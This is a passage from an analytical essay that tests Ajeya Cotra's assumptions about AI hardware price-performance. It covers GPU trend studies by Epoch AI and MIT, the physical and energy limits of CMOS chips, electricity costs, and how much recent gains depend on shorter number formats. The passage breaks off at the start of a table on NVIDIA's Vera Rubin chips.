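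Cotra's figure held up better than her account of the recent past. She had assumed that price-performance doubled only every three to four years from 2008 to 2018. At 3.5 years per doubling, it would have risen about sevenfold over that decade, compared with about 17-fold at Epoch AI's rate. Epoch AI's interval also includes the 2.3-year doubling time that Sandberg and Bostrom had found for FLOPS on older processors. The average chip's price-performance, measured in floating-point operations, may therefore never have left its long-run trend, and Cotra may have reached a good estimate by averaging a rate that was too fast with one that was too slow.

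A reader who commented on Epoch AI's study wrote that three significant figures seemed excessive when individual chips in the plot differed by more than an order of magnitude. The reader added that the data from before 2008 appeared to behave differently from the rest and that, judged by eye, price-performance in the later data took more than four years to double. With 470 chips, a slope can be determined well even when each chip lies far from the line, so the starting date is a bigger problem than the scatter. The confidence interval is based on the assumption that one straight line describes the whole period, and the study contains no separate fit from 2008 onwards. Such a fit might have reproduced the slow decade that Cotra and AI Impacts described.

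Even an exact match with Epoch AI's main trend would only partly test Cotra's assumption, because the trend covers only 32-bit arithmetic and her assumption allows the number format to change. On the V100, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic could add up to three doublings that the trend leaves out, equal to seven and a half years of progress at Cotra's rate. Epoch AI found no significant difference between the growth rates of 16-bit and 32-bit price-performance, but the 16-bit trend compares chips only by their 16-bit speeds, so it also leaves out the gain from switching.

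A commenter on *How rapidly are GPUs improving in price performance* argued that energy use per operation was falling faster than hardware prices, so the total cost of AI computing must be falling faster too. The effect is probably modest because electricity is usually a small share of the cost of an AI chip.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu did not project their trend forward in the 2022 study. The trend covers fifteen years, while Cotra's curve reaches its ceiling only after more than fifty years of the same growth.

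### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post, makes the opposite complaint, that a doubling time of two to three years is too slow. Its author starts from Ray Kurzweil's plot of how much computing speed $1,000 has bought since 1900. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's plot bends upwards, so the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. The author fits a curve to the plot and finds a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023. The post adds AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card with a 32-bit speed of 21.4 trillion operations per second, as a recent example on the trend.

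The author attributes the longer doubling times in recent studies to the studies' narrow scope. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as it matures. A study of GPUs alone may therefore capture the slowdown in GPU progress but miss the next technology's rapid improvement. The author expects roughly a tenfold gain by 2030 if growth is exponential, and closer to a thousandfold if the longer pattern of accelerating growth continues. Cotra had used the same history as a reason to assume somewhat faster growth than the recent trend. The author goes much further, expecting the next technology to arrive soon enough to keep growth accelerating.

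Commenters questioned the fit. One asked how the curve could produce a thousandfold gain in seven years, and what would happen if the author tested the method on past data. The author replied that the fit was by eye and the number approximate, but that a gain below a hundredfold seemed unlikely. A constant doubling time of 0.93 years would give a gain of about 180-fold by 2030. A thousandfold gain requires an average doubling time of 0.70 years, so most of the difference between the two gains depends on the doubling time shortening further.

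A former chip designer in the thread offered figures that suggest progress is slowing, contrary to the accelerating curve. In Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware, the first hundredfold gain in price-performance after 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the latest, ending with the RX 7600, took eleven. The doubling time therefore rose from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7, which is still shorter than Cotra's 2.5 years. However, AI Impacts examined an earlier version of the list in 2015, called it dubious, and could not verify many of its prices and speeds, so the list is poor evidence for either side.

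The studies that AI Impacts reviewed also suggest a simpler explanation for the upward bend, a single jump in the growth rate when electronic computers replaced mechanical ones. Before the 1940s, performance per dollar grew about tenfold every 20 years in Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, while Nordhaus found that it fell. After 1940, it grew tenfold about every five years. Growth did not accelerate steadily after the jump, since Nordhaus's rate for the 1960s and 1970s was well below his average since 1940.

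Several commenters raised physical limits, such as that transistors can't be made smaller than atoms. The author answered that the plot concerns price as well as speed, so cheaper manufacturing could continue the trend even if chips stopped getting faster. Another commenter pointed to reports that 80–90% of the sale price of NVIDIA's best chips was profit, which would allow a tenfold price cut. The former chip designer replied that the reported manufacturing cost might leave out testing and packaging, and that it excluded research. AMD, which made the card on the plot, had an operating profit of only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion in 2023. In any case, a cut in profit margins, like a bulk discount, would lower the price of compute only once.

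The thread also shows how easily a change of units can be mistaken for progress. The author listed NVIDIA's RTX 4090 at about 83 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A commenter replied that 83 trillion was the speed of the card's general-purpose circuits at 16 or 32 bits, and that its specialised matrix circuits reached 661 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, or 1,321 trillion with sparsity. The highest figure is 16 times the lowest for the same card at the same price, and at Cotra's rate price-performance would take ten years to improve that much.

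## Why should the improvement level off, and where?

Price-performance cannot double every 2.5 years forever, because a transistor cannot be smaller than an atom and every operation uses some energy. Cotra assumed it would level off at 1e24 FLOP per dollar, seven orders of magnitude above her estimate for 2020. She could account for about two of those orders by multiplying specific improvements together, and she relied on judgement for the rest.

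### The gains Cotra could list

Cotra's calculation includes the one-time sixfold gain she expected from specialising chips for deep learning. As Hadshar quotes her, about a factor of three would come from reducing the cost of communication (moving numbers between the arithmetic units, the memory and other chips). Communication made up roughly 70–80% of the cost of a GPU, and Cotra had heard that designers were already moving towards more arithmetic per number moved. They could go further by placing memory closer to the circuits that use it. The remaining factor of two would come from training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

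The factor of three looks slightly generous. If communication makes up 75% of the cost and arithmetic 25%, cutting communication until it costs no more than arithmetic only halves the total. A threefold saving would require a ninefold cut in communication costs. Chips have at least moved in the direction Cotra expected. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only every four years, much more slowly than arithmetic speed. But a chip with more arithmetic per unit of bandwidth saves money only if the training program can reuse each number many times before fetching the next.

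The switch to 8-bit numbers is easier to defend, since it roughly doubles a chip's speed. But developers can halve the number of bits only a few times. Four halvings reduce 16 bits to one, and training would probably fail before that. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* calls it implausible that gains from shorter formats could continue.

Specialisation has a similar limit. AI chips are more cost-effective than general-purpose ones partly because a general-purpose processor uses much of its circuitry to fetch and schedule instructions, while an AI chip shares that circuitry among many arithmetic units (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2020). Once the shared part is a small fraction of the chip, sharing it more widely saves little.

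Cotra's full list, which also includes better transistors and economic changes, multiplies to a 144-fold gain. That would raise FLOP per dollar from 1e17 in 2020 to 1.4e19, which her curve reaches around 2038. She was most confident in the curve until about 2040, so the gains on her list last until roughly the end of that period. From there, the curve has to rise by another factor of 70,000 to reach the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) puts the whole rise at around six orders of magnitude and attributes it to transistor scaling, specialisation and economic efficiency, but Cotra's numbers for these sources account for only a little over two orders of magnitude.

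The remainder would have to come from unforeseen progress in silicon or from a different kind of hardware, and nobody can calculate such gains in advance. To her, optical computing seemed the closest alternative because some companies were already working on it, while three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing seemed more distant.

It is unclear whether the ceiling of 1e24 already allows for these technologies. Cotra bet that FLOP per dollar would eventually move past "the plateau" right after saying that she had been listing foreseeable improvements to silicon, so she may have meant the level where those improvements run out, which is closer to 1e19 than to 1e24. A team in the forecasting tournament seems to have read her this way, since it wrote that new technology could break "the foreseen plateau" and keep prices falling past 2040. If she did mean that, 1e24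 is a compromise between a silicon plateau in the late 2030s and the possibility of much cheaper exotic hardware. Otherwise, it is a ceiling for silicon itself, which is hard to reconcile with the physics.

### How small a transistor can get

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. Manufacturers can fit more transistors on the same area of silicon by making them smaller. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats about every 0.5 nanometres, so no part of a silicon transistor can be much smaller than that. Problems start before parts reach that size, because electrons can cross a barrier only a few atoms thick by quantum tunnelling even while the switch is off, and small manufacturing irregularities become large relative to the part.

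Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, who built Epoch AI's model, used these limits to estimate when GPUs would stop getting faster. They examined 21 features in a dataset of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two features, the number of cores and the process size (a manufacturer's label for its generation of transistors), explained 95% of the variation in speed on a logarithmic scale.

The researchers extrapolated both trends until each reached a limit. They assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at a size above 0.7 nanometres and most likely below 3. The lower figure is the thickness of the thinnest part of a prototype transistor from 2020. After that, designers could still add cores by using fewer transistors for each one. The lowest number of transistors per core was 600,000 among all GPUs in the dataset and about 2.4 million among those used for machine learning, so the researchers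 centred their second limit between these values.

Across 1,000 runs of the projection with different limits, the median case had transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and designers run out of room for more cores around 2033. The projected performance of the best GPUs levelled off at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, not counting the specialised matrix circuits that AI training uses.

The low end of this range leaves almost no room for progress, since the general-purpose circuits of NVIDIA's RTX 4090 already reach about 8.3e13. The model also gives a higher plateau for the median GPU, 3e14 to 5e15, than for the best GPUs. The researchers found this counterintuitive, because the same physical limits apply to both, and they trusted the figure for the best GPUs more. The plateau evidently depends on how steeply they extrapolated the trends as well as on the size of atoms.

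Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also converted their limit into 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and a three-year service life. That would put ordinary GPUs within a factor of 10 to 100 of Cotra's ceiling. But a GPU that runs at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s for three years performs about 1e22 to 1e23 operations in total, so they appear not to have divided by its price. At $10,000 per GPU, the range drops to 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP per dollar. Switching from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit matrix circuits raises this roughly tenfold, according to the 2023 Epoch AI study, to 1e19 to 1e20. Cotra's list of silicon improvements ends in the same range, although the match depends on the GPU price, since the result would be ten times higher at $1,000.

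In the comments on a forum copy of *Predicting GPU performance*, one of the researchers said they had wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found future prices too hard to estimate.

The model also leaves out three-dimensional designs. Epoch AI cites a 2021 analysis by Veedrac, which estimated that transistor density could improve 20- to 100-fold. How much of that improvement manufacturers can get depends on whether they can stack layers of circuits without too much overhead for wiring and power.

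### How little energy an operation can use

When an ordinary chip overwrites a bit, it destroys information, and thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat this releases. This minimum, Landauer's bound, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, it is about 3e-21 joules per bit.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how close chips could come to this bound using CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires, and assumed 4-bit arithmetic to get an optimistic limit.

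A transistor that switched at Landauer's bound would be unreliable, because random heat could flip it. Reliable switching probably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, and the researchers allowed for 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules per switch. They then estimated how many transistors have to switch for each operation. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at a time, so the minimum is about 30.

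Real chips have much more circuitry than that. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is about ten times what the multipliers need. The researchers therefore allowed for between 30 and 3,000 switches per operation. Switching alone would then cap a chip's efficiency somewhere between 3.3e14 and 1.1e18 FLOP per joule.

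A chip uses energy to charge a wire when it sends a signal, and loses that energy as heat when the wire discharges. The loss grows with the length of the wire and with the square of the voltage. A smaller transistor uses less energy, but a centimetre of wire stores about as much charge at a given voltage as it did in 2007. Thinner wires have more resistance and carry signals more slowly. Wider gaps between wires would reduce the stored charge but spread out the chip, so signals would have further to travel, and even light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100.

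The largest savings could come from lower voltage. Current chips run at about 0.7 volts, and the researchers considered 0.1 to 0.6. At much lower voltages, the currents in the "on" and "off" states become too similar for complex circuits to work reliably. The assumptions about wires allow for anything from about 2e13 to 1e19 FLOP per joule. (The study lists an upper end of 1.3e18, but its inputs give 1.3e19.)

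The final source of loss is leakage, the current that passes through a transistor while it is off. In the early 2000s, the industry expected leakage to become the largest use of power. With an older, flat type of transistor, a chip with as many transistors as an H100 would leak about 520 watts, while the H100's total power is 700 watts. In the 2010s, manufacturers moved to FinFETs, in which the gate surrounds a raised fin of silicon on three sides. With these, the same chip would leak only about 0.01 watts, so Ho and colleagues concluded that they could ignore leakage.

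They drew random values from their ranges for switching and wiring. The resulting limit has a geometric mean of 4.7e15 FLOP per joule and a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. At the middle of the ranges, switching and wiring each use about 5e-17 joules per operation, so eliminating one of them would only double the limit.

The figure of 4.7e15 applies to 4-bit operations, while an H100 performs about 1.4e12 16-bit operations per joule. To compare the two, the researchers assumed that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, because long multiplication of two 16-bit numbers takes 16 times as many single-bit multiplications as that of two 4-bit numbers. The 16-bit limit is then 2.9e14 operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as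 it has on recent GPUs, chips will reach the limit in the early 2040s.

In practice, halving the number of bits tends to double a chip's speed rather than quadruple it, because the chip also has to store and move the numbers. If the limit also doubled with each halving, the H100 would be about 840-fold below it at 16 bits, and the improvement could continue until the late 2040s.

On the other hand, the estimate includes only the wires within the arithmetic unit. The researchers put the energy needed to fetch a bit from main memory at about 5 picojoules on current hardware. Fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times the energy of a 16-bit operation. This is workable only because chips reuse numbers many times, and any energy they use for memory lowers the limit.

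The industry's own projections, in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, also show less shrinking. In the 2022 edition, the spacing between gates shrinks from 48 nanometres on a "3-nanometre" process to only 38 by 2037, whereas Ho and colleagues considered spacings down to 2.5. According to Epoch AI, the same edition projects that the shrinking of a chip's basic dimensions will slow and level off around 2028.

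### Testing the ceiling against electricity

Electricity prices limit FLOP per dollar even if chips cost nothing. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 20 kilowatt-hours, or 7.2e7 joules. Performing 1e24 FLOP with that energy would require 1.4e16 FLOP per joule. An H100 at full speed performs 1.4e12 FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers, about 10,000 times fewer.

The table shows the same test for Ho and colleagues' estimate of the CMOS limit, using their rule that energy grows with the square of the number of bits.

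| Number format | CMOS limit (FLOP per joule) | FLOP per dollar if chips are free | Shortfall from 1e24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.7e15 | 3.4e23 | 3-fold |
| 8-bit | 1.2e15 | 8.5e22 | 12-fold |
| 16-bit | 2.9e14 | 2.1e22 | 47-fold |

If the uncertainty in the estimated limit is roughly log-normal, the chance that the true limit is high enough for 1e24 FLOP per dollar is about 25% with 4-bit numbers, 6% with 8-bit numbers and 1% with 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit case is closest to Cotra's assumptions, because her list of improvements stopped at 8 bits. 4-bit operations are also less precise, so a model might need more of them to learn the same thing.

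Free chips are an extreme assumption. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. If electricity remained one eleventh of the total cost, reaching the ceiling would take 1.5e17 FLOP per joule, more than 30 times the 4-bit limit. Cheaper electricity could reduce the efficiency required, but even with free chips at the 4-bit limit, electricity would have to cost less than 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour to reach the ceiling.

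A price-performance of 1e24 FLOP per dollar therefore probably requires a technology beyond CMOS. For CMOS alone, a ceiling of 2e22 to 3e23 is easier to defend, and including the cost of hardware should lower it further. The difference would matter only late in the forecast, because Cotra's curve, with the higher starting level from her 2022 revision, reaches 2e22 around 2056 and 3e23 around 2066.

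### Technologies beyond the CMOS limit

Ho and colleagues defined CMOS narrowly, excluding chips that compute inside their memory, carry signals as light, use analog circuits or recover the energy of each switch. Some of these are closer to existing products than the term "beyond CMOS" suggests.

Optical hardware has so far made more progress in communication than in computing. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a blog post on possible successors to current chips, reports that optical computing start-ups have turned to making optical links for ordinary data centres. The author takes this as a bad sign for optical computing. But better links could still bring some of the savings in communication costs that Cotra expected. The same post reports that small errors in analog computing accumulate from one step to the next, and that most companies that tried it have failed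 or switched to digital circuits.

Only reversible computing avoids Landauer's bound, because its circuits do not destroy information. They change state gradually and recover most of the stored energy. A commenter on *Moore's law, AI, and the pace of progress* called it a very small-scale laboratory curiosity, and another placed its readiness between self-replicating space probes and warp drive. Even if it worked, its circuits would perform fewer operations per second because they switch gradually. A developer would need more chips for the same training run, so hardware would have to be very cheap for the energy savings to outweigh the cost of the extra chips.

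Three-dimensional circuits could shorten wires and raise density, but each operation would still give off heat, which is harder to remove from the middle of a stack. Quantum computers offer large speed-ups only for particular kinds of problem and are unlikely to make ordinary multiplications cheaper.

Epoch AI also gives an economic reason to doubt that current transistors will be replaced quickly. Manufacturers have spent decades and enormous sums refining them, so even a better technology would need a lot of time and money to catch up. Cotra gave more weight to earlier changes of technology, such as the move from vacuum tubes to transistors. Hadshar attributes most of the long-run disagreement between Cotra and the tournament's forecasters to different views on how likely technologies such as optical computing were to lower prices.

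### When costs stop falling first

Prices could level off before chips reach any physical limit, because each new generation of transistors costs more to manufacture. According to published estimates, transistors became 86% smaller in area between the 12-nanometre process, which NVIDIA used for the V100, and the 3-nanometre process. But the price of a silicon wafer rose 2.6-fold, and the cost per transistor only halved. Between the 5- and 3-nanometre processes, transistors shrank by about a third while their cost fell by just 4%. Cotra's threefold gain from better transistors therefore seems reasonable as an estimate of cost, even if density can still improve much more.

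The cost of research could also end the trend. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledge that research spending cannot keep growing exponentially and that new ideas may be getting harder to find. If a new generation of hardware costs more to develop than buyers will pay for it, manufacturers have no reason to build it, even if it is physically possible.

However, chips could keep getting cheaper for a while after miniaturisation ends. A factory would no longer become outdated after a few years, so its owner could spread the construction cost over many more chips. Epoch AI also expects users to replace their chips less often. Two of the twofold gains on Cotra's list come from such changes. These changes lower the price of a FLOP without making chips faster, so they would not help a developer who is short of time. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* argues that if the largest AI companies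 are constrained by time rather than cost, the compute they use should grow with the speed and number of cores of their chips.

Cheaper hardware would also make electricity a larger part of the cost. The hardware price matters more at present, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds that performance has grown faster per watt than per dollar. But Ho and colleagues noted that the electricity for a specialised chip was becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing it, before the seller's markup. An H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, which suggests that it costs very roughly $3,000 to manufacture. Selling it at that price would cut the five-year cost of chip and electricity from $33,000 to about $6,000, raising FLOP per dollar 5.5-fold. After that, even free chips would only double FLOP per dollar, and any further gain would have to come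 from cheaper electricity or more operations per joule.

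## How fast has price-performance improved since 2020?

Estimates of price-performance doubling time made since the biological anchors report range from about 1.7 to 2.6 years, so Cotra's 2.5 years is near the slow end. They differ mainly because the researchers counted different kinds of operations and gave the most weight to different chips.

### The 32-bit trend up to 2023

In November 2023, Epoch AI followed its 2022 GPU study with one of 47 accelerators that researchers had commonly used for machine learning since 2010. For the 33 with usable prices, 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.1 years (90% interval 1.6 to 2.9 years), or grew by 39% a year. The 2022 study had found almost the same rate for a smaller set of machine-learning GPUs, and a doubling time of 2.5 years for GPUs in general, the same as Cotra's.

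The researchers took each chip's release price, corrected it for inflation and spread it over two years of use, as Cotra had done. Some chips, such as Google's TPUs, had no release price because customers could only rent them. For these, the researchers used Google's cloud prices on a single day in July 2023 and assumed a 40% profit margin.

Comparing chips by their 32-bit speed makes AI chips look worse than they are. The best chip by this measure was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, at 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar over two years at peak speed. An H100 bought for $30,000 would manage about 1.4e17, or one thirtieth as much. But the H100 is about 15 times faster with 16-bit numbers in its matrix circuits than with 32-bit numbers in its general-purpose ones, and its links to other chips are much faster than the gaming card's. Gaming cards also rank differently at lower precision, with NVIDIA's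 RTX 4090 performing about ten times as many 4-bit operations per dollar as the AMD card.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts the 32-bit speeds of GPUs in Epoch AI's dataset against their launch prices in 2024 dollars. The February 2026 version of the chart's data file, Our World in Data's *Computational performance per dollar* (2025), lists 51 chips. The newest is AMD's MI300X from December 2023, so the series ends before NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which went on sale in late 2024.

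A 32-bit series would miss most of Blackwell's improvement in speed. According to Epoch AI's list of peak speeds, NVIDIA's best data-centre chip improved from 6.7e13 to only 8e13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic between the H100 of 2022 and the Blackwell Ultra of 2025. In 16-bit matrix arithmetic, it became 2.5 times as fast. Because the newer chip also costs more, 32-bit price-performance would appear to have fallen.

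### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* (2026) avoids both problems by adjusting for the number format and weighting each chip by its sales. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it calculates:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

The calculations cover 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Performance is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so a 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones. An H100 performs 9.9e14 16-bit operations per second, or 1.6e16 bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that is 6.1e11 bit-operations per second per dollar.

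A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the twelve quarterly values gives growth of 49% a year in constant dollars, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, or 2.3 to 1.4 years per doubling. Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years equals 32% a year, just below this range. Without the inflation correction, growth is 45% a year.

The averages below come from combining Epoch AI's figures for individual chips.

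| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | H100 and H200 share | Blackwell share | Bit-operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 48% | 0% | 5.6e11 |
| Q4 2023 | 15.5 | 86% | 0% | 5.5e11 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 70% | 0% | 5.9e11 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 51% | 20% | 7.8e11 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 14% | 60% | 1.2e12 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 1% | 79% | 1.4e12 |

Price-performance grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and the similar H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. In the last quarter of 2025, when the switch was nearly complete, price-performance rose by only about 2%.

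The first and last values in the table, 5.6e11 and 1.4e12, imply slower growth than the fitted line: a factor of 2.5 over 2.75 years, or about 40% a year. This estimate depends only on what buyers purchased in two quarters, whereas the line uses all twelve. Early in 2023, nearly a third of spending went to a mixed group of chips, including older TPUs, that offered more performance per dollar than the H100. The average dipped as the H100 replaced them. The fitted line therefore starts about 20% below the first value but ends only about 8% below the last, so it rises threefold. Starting the comparison one quarter later would raise the 40% estimate to 48%.

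Epoch AI calculated its interval by resampling the quarters. This accounts for scatter around the line, but not for the twelve quarters spanning little more than one product cycle. A window that began with Blackwell's arrival would show much faster growth, and one that ended just before it would show almost none.

A sales-weighted average also changes for reasons that have little to do with technology. In 2024, for example, about a tenth of spending went to the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed to comply with US rules on exports to China. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, so its disappearance from the figures by the end of 2025 raised the average.

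### NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since 2007

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by Emanuele Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT, covers a much longer period but only one manufacturer. The researchers collected specifications for 102 data-centre GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025, and fitted an exponential trend to each measure.

| Measure, all GPUs | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
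|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 |
| 64-bit speed | 20–40% | 3.79–2.05 |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 |
| Release price | 15% | 5.03 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | 2.5 |

Rising prices offset much of the gain in speed, and they rose fastest for the best chips. The release price of each year's fastest GPU grew by 23% a year. Speed per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly for these chips than for the full set of GPUs studied.

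The researchers did not adjust prices for inflation, which averaged about 2.5% a year over the period. In constant dollars, the 16-bit figure would be about 44% a year, or a doubling every 1.9 years. They found release prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs. NVIDIA rarely publishes prices for its top data-centre chips and sells many of them in negotiated bulk deals, so a "release price" is often an estimate.

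The 16-bit trend includes a change that NVIDIA cannot repeat. Its GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for the older chips. They estimate that 16-bit circuits, followed in 2017 by tensor cores (circuits that multiply small matrices in one step), raised speed by roughly a factor of ten. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold gain equals about 14% a year. The 32-bit trend includes a similar change because from 2020 it follows TF32, a format that NVIDIA presents as a replacement for 32-bit numbers but uses only 19 bits.

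The MIT researchers also calculated trends with sparsity, a shortcut that large training runs normally cannot use. This raised the growth in 16-bit speed per dollar to 50% a year. The similarity to Epoch AI's 49% is a coincidence, because Epoch AI's figure covers three years and is adjusted for inflation, while the MIT figure covers 18 years and assumes sparsity.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Period | What counts as performance | Prices | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
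|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs | 2010–2023 | 32-bit operations | Release, constant dollars | 39% | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, GPUs in general | 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | Release, constant dollars | 32% | 2.5 |
| MIT, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 32-bit, then 19-bit operations | Release, current dollars | 31% | 2.5 |
| MIT, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 32-bit, then 16-bit operations | Release, current dollars | 41% | 2.0 |
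| Epoch AI, weighted by sales | 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | Estimated purchase, constant dollars | 49% | 1.7 |

Between its 2023 and 2026 studies, Epoch AI also estimated that performance per dollar improves by around 30% each year, which corresponds to a doubling every 2.6 years (Rahman, 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*). It calculated the price of each GPU as an eighth of the cost of a complete eight-GPU NVIDIA server, including the links between the chips. A developer who trains large models needs the whole server, so this price is closer to the real cost than the price of a card alone.

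The 2024 estimate also adjusted for inflation using a price index for the data industry instead of the consumer price index. Our World in Data debated this choice and settled on consumer prices because they show what else the money could have bought, whereas an industry index tracks the prices of that industry's own products. The consumer index is the natural match for forecasts that, like Cotra's, state future spending in ordinary constant dollars.

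A chip's price can also fall after its release, which release prices don't capture. In Epoch AI's 2026 study, the H100's price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which raises its performance per dollar by about a quarter after adjusting for inflation. The study uses a single price for every other chip, so it probably misses some later discounts.

The MIT researchers attribute the faster growth in speed they found to covering only the chips that most AI companies use, and to treating tensor cores as successors to the older circuits. Epoch AI had tracked the two kinds of circuit separately, so its 16-bit trend left out the jump from one to the other. The MIT researchers also review an estimate by Martin Baily and colleagues, who found that the price per operation fell by about 24% a year. This means price-performance grew by 32% a year, doubling every 2.5 years, the same as Cotra's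 figure. The estimate comes from a database that includes laptop and gaming GPUs, and it leaves out tensor cores.

Epoch AI's 2026 study also prices chips inconsistently. It values NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay, including NVIDIA's profit, but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. In the second quarter of 2025, the v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for 9% of the spending and 24% of the performance.

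This inconsistency affects the level of price-performance more than its growth. The same kind of line fitted to only the NVIDIA chips that Epoch AI lists separately gives growth of about 48% a year, almost the same as for all 24 chips. The prices could matter more in future, because Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers. Epoch AI's data do not yet include those sales.

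The data includes the newer TPU v7, but Epoch AI groups it with other chips. That group's performance per dollar rose by 86% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. New chips such as the v7 and AMD's MI355X may explain the increase, but the grouped figures do not show how much each contributed.

### How much of the gain comes from shorter numbers

Epoch AI's 2023 study found that a chip's matrix circuits were on average about 5 times as fast with 19-bit TF32 numbers as the same chip's ordinary 32-bit circuits. They were about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, 13 times with 8-bit integers and 18 times with 4-bit integers.

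Going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers should by itself roughly double the speed, so shorter numbers explain only part of the speedup. The rest comes from the design of the matrix circuits, which need fewer instructions and store temporary data less often for each multiplication. Manufacturers build these circuits mostly for short formats, so developers usually get both improvements together.

Multiplying operations by bits, as Epoch AI did in 2026, removes the effect of shorter numbers only if halving the bits doubles the speed. On Blackwell Ultra, halving the bits can more than double the speed. The MIT researchers list the B300 at 4.5e15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 1.4e16 with 4-bit numbers, or 3.1 times as many. The chip therefore performs about 50% more bit-operations per second in its 4-bit format than in its longer ones.

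Epoch AI appears to use the higher score for the GB300, the version of Blackwell Ultra that accounted for more than half of all spending by the end of 2025. It rates the GB300 at about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016, which performs 1.9e13 16-bit operations per second. That would be 3.8e15 operations per second, but the GB300's GPU reaches only 2.5e15 in 16-bit arithmetic. The GB300 is no faster than the older GB200 at 16-bit arithmetic, so its one-third advantage in performance per dollar seems to come entirely from 4-bit arithmetic.

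Scoring the GB300 on its 16-bit speed instead lowers the fitted growth from 49% to about 40% a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 to about 2 years. The slower rate is close to the MIT result for 16-bit speed per dollar and to Epoch AI's 2023 estimate. A large part of the apparent acceleration since 2023 may therefore reflect Nvidia's decision to devote more of its newest chip to 4-bit arithmetic.

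The same figures allow a rough comparison across the period since Cotra's report. The A100 went on sale in May 2020, and the GB300 appears in the sales data five years later. US consumer prices rose by about 17% between the A100's launch and early 2023, where Epoch AI's series begins. Adjusting the A100's price for this inflation as well gives the following gains for a developer who trained in 16-bit arithmetic on the A100.

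| Format used on the GB300 | Gain in operations per dollar since the A100 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9× | 3.3 |
| 8-bit | 5.7× | 2.0 |
| 4-bit | 17× | 1.2 |

Price-performance improved more slowly than Cotra assumed for developers who stayed with 16-bit numbers, and faster for those who switched to 8-bit numbers. Cotra included the switch to 8 bits in her list of improvements, so the 8-bit row is the fairest test of her rate. The 4-bit row shows the maximum hardware improvement available to a developer who can train entirely in 4 bits.

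### Whether shorter formats can keep helping

NVIDIA's 2026 generation, Vera Rubin, continues the shift. Wccftech, a hardware news site, published a table of Rubin's speeds per GPU, and NVIDIA's specifications for a data centre with 40,000 of these GPUs work out to the same values.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit FLOP/s | 8-bit FLOP/s | 4-bit FLOP/s |
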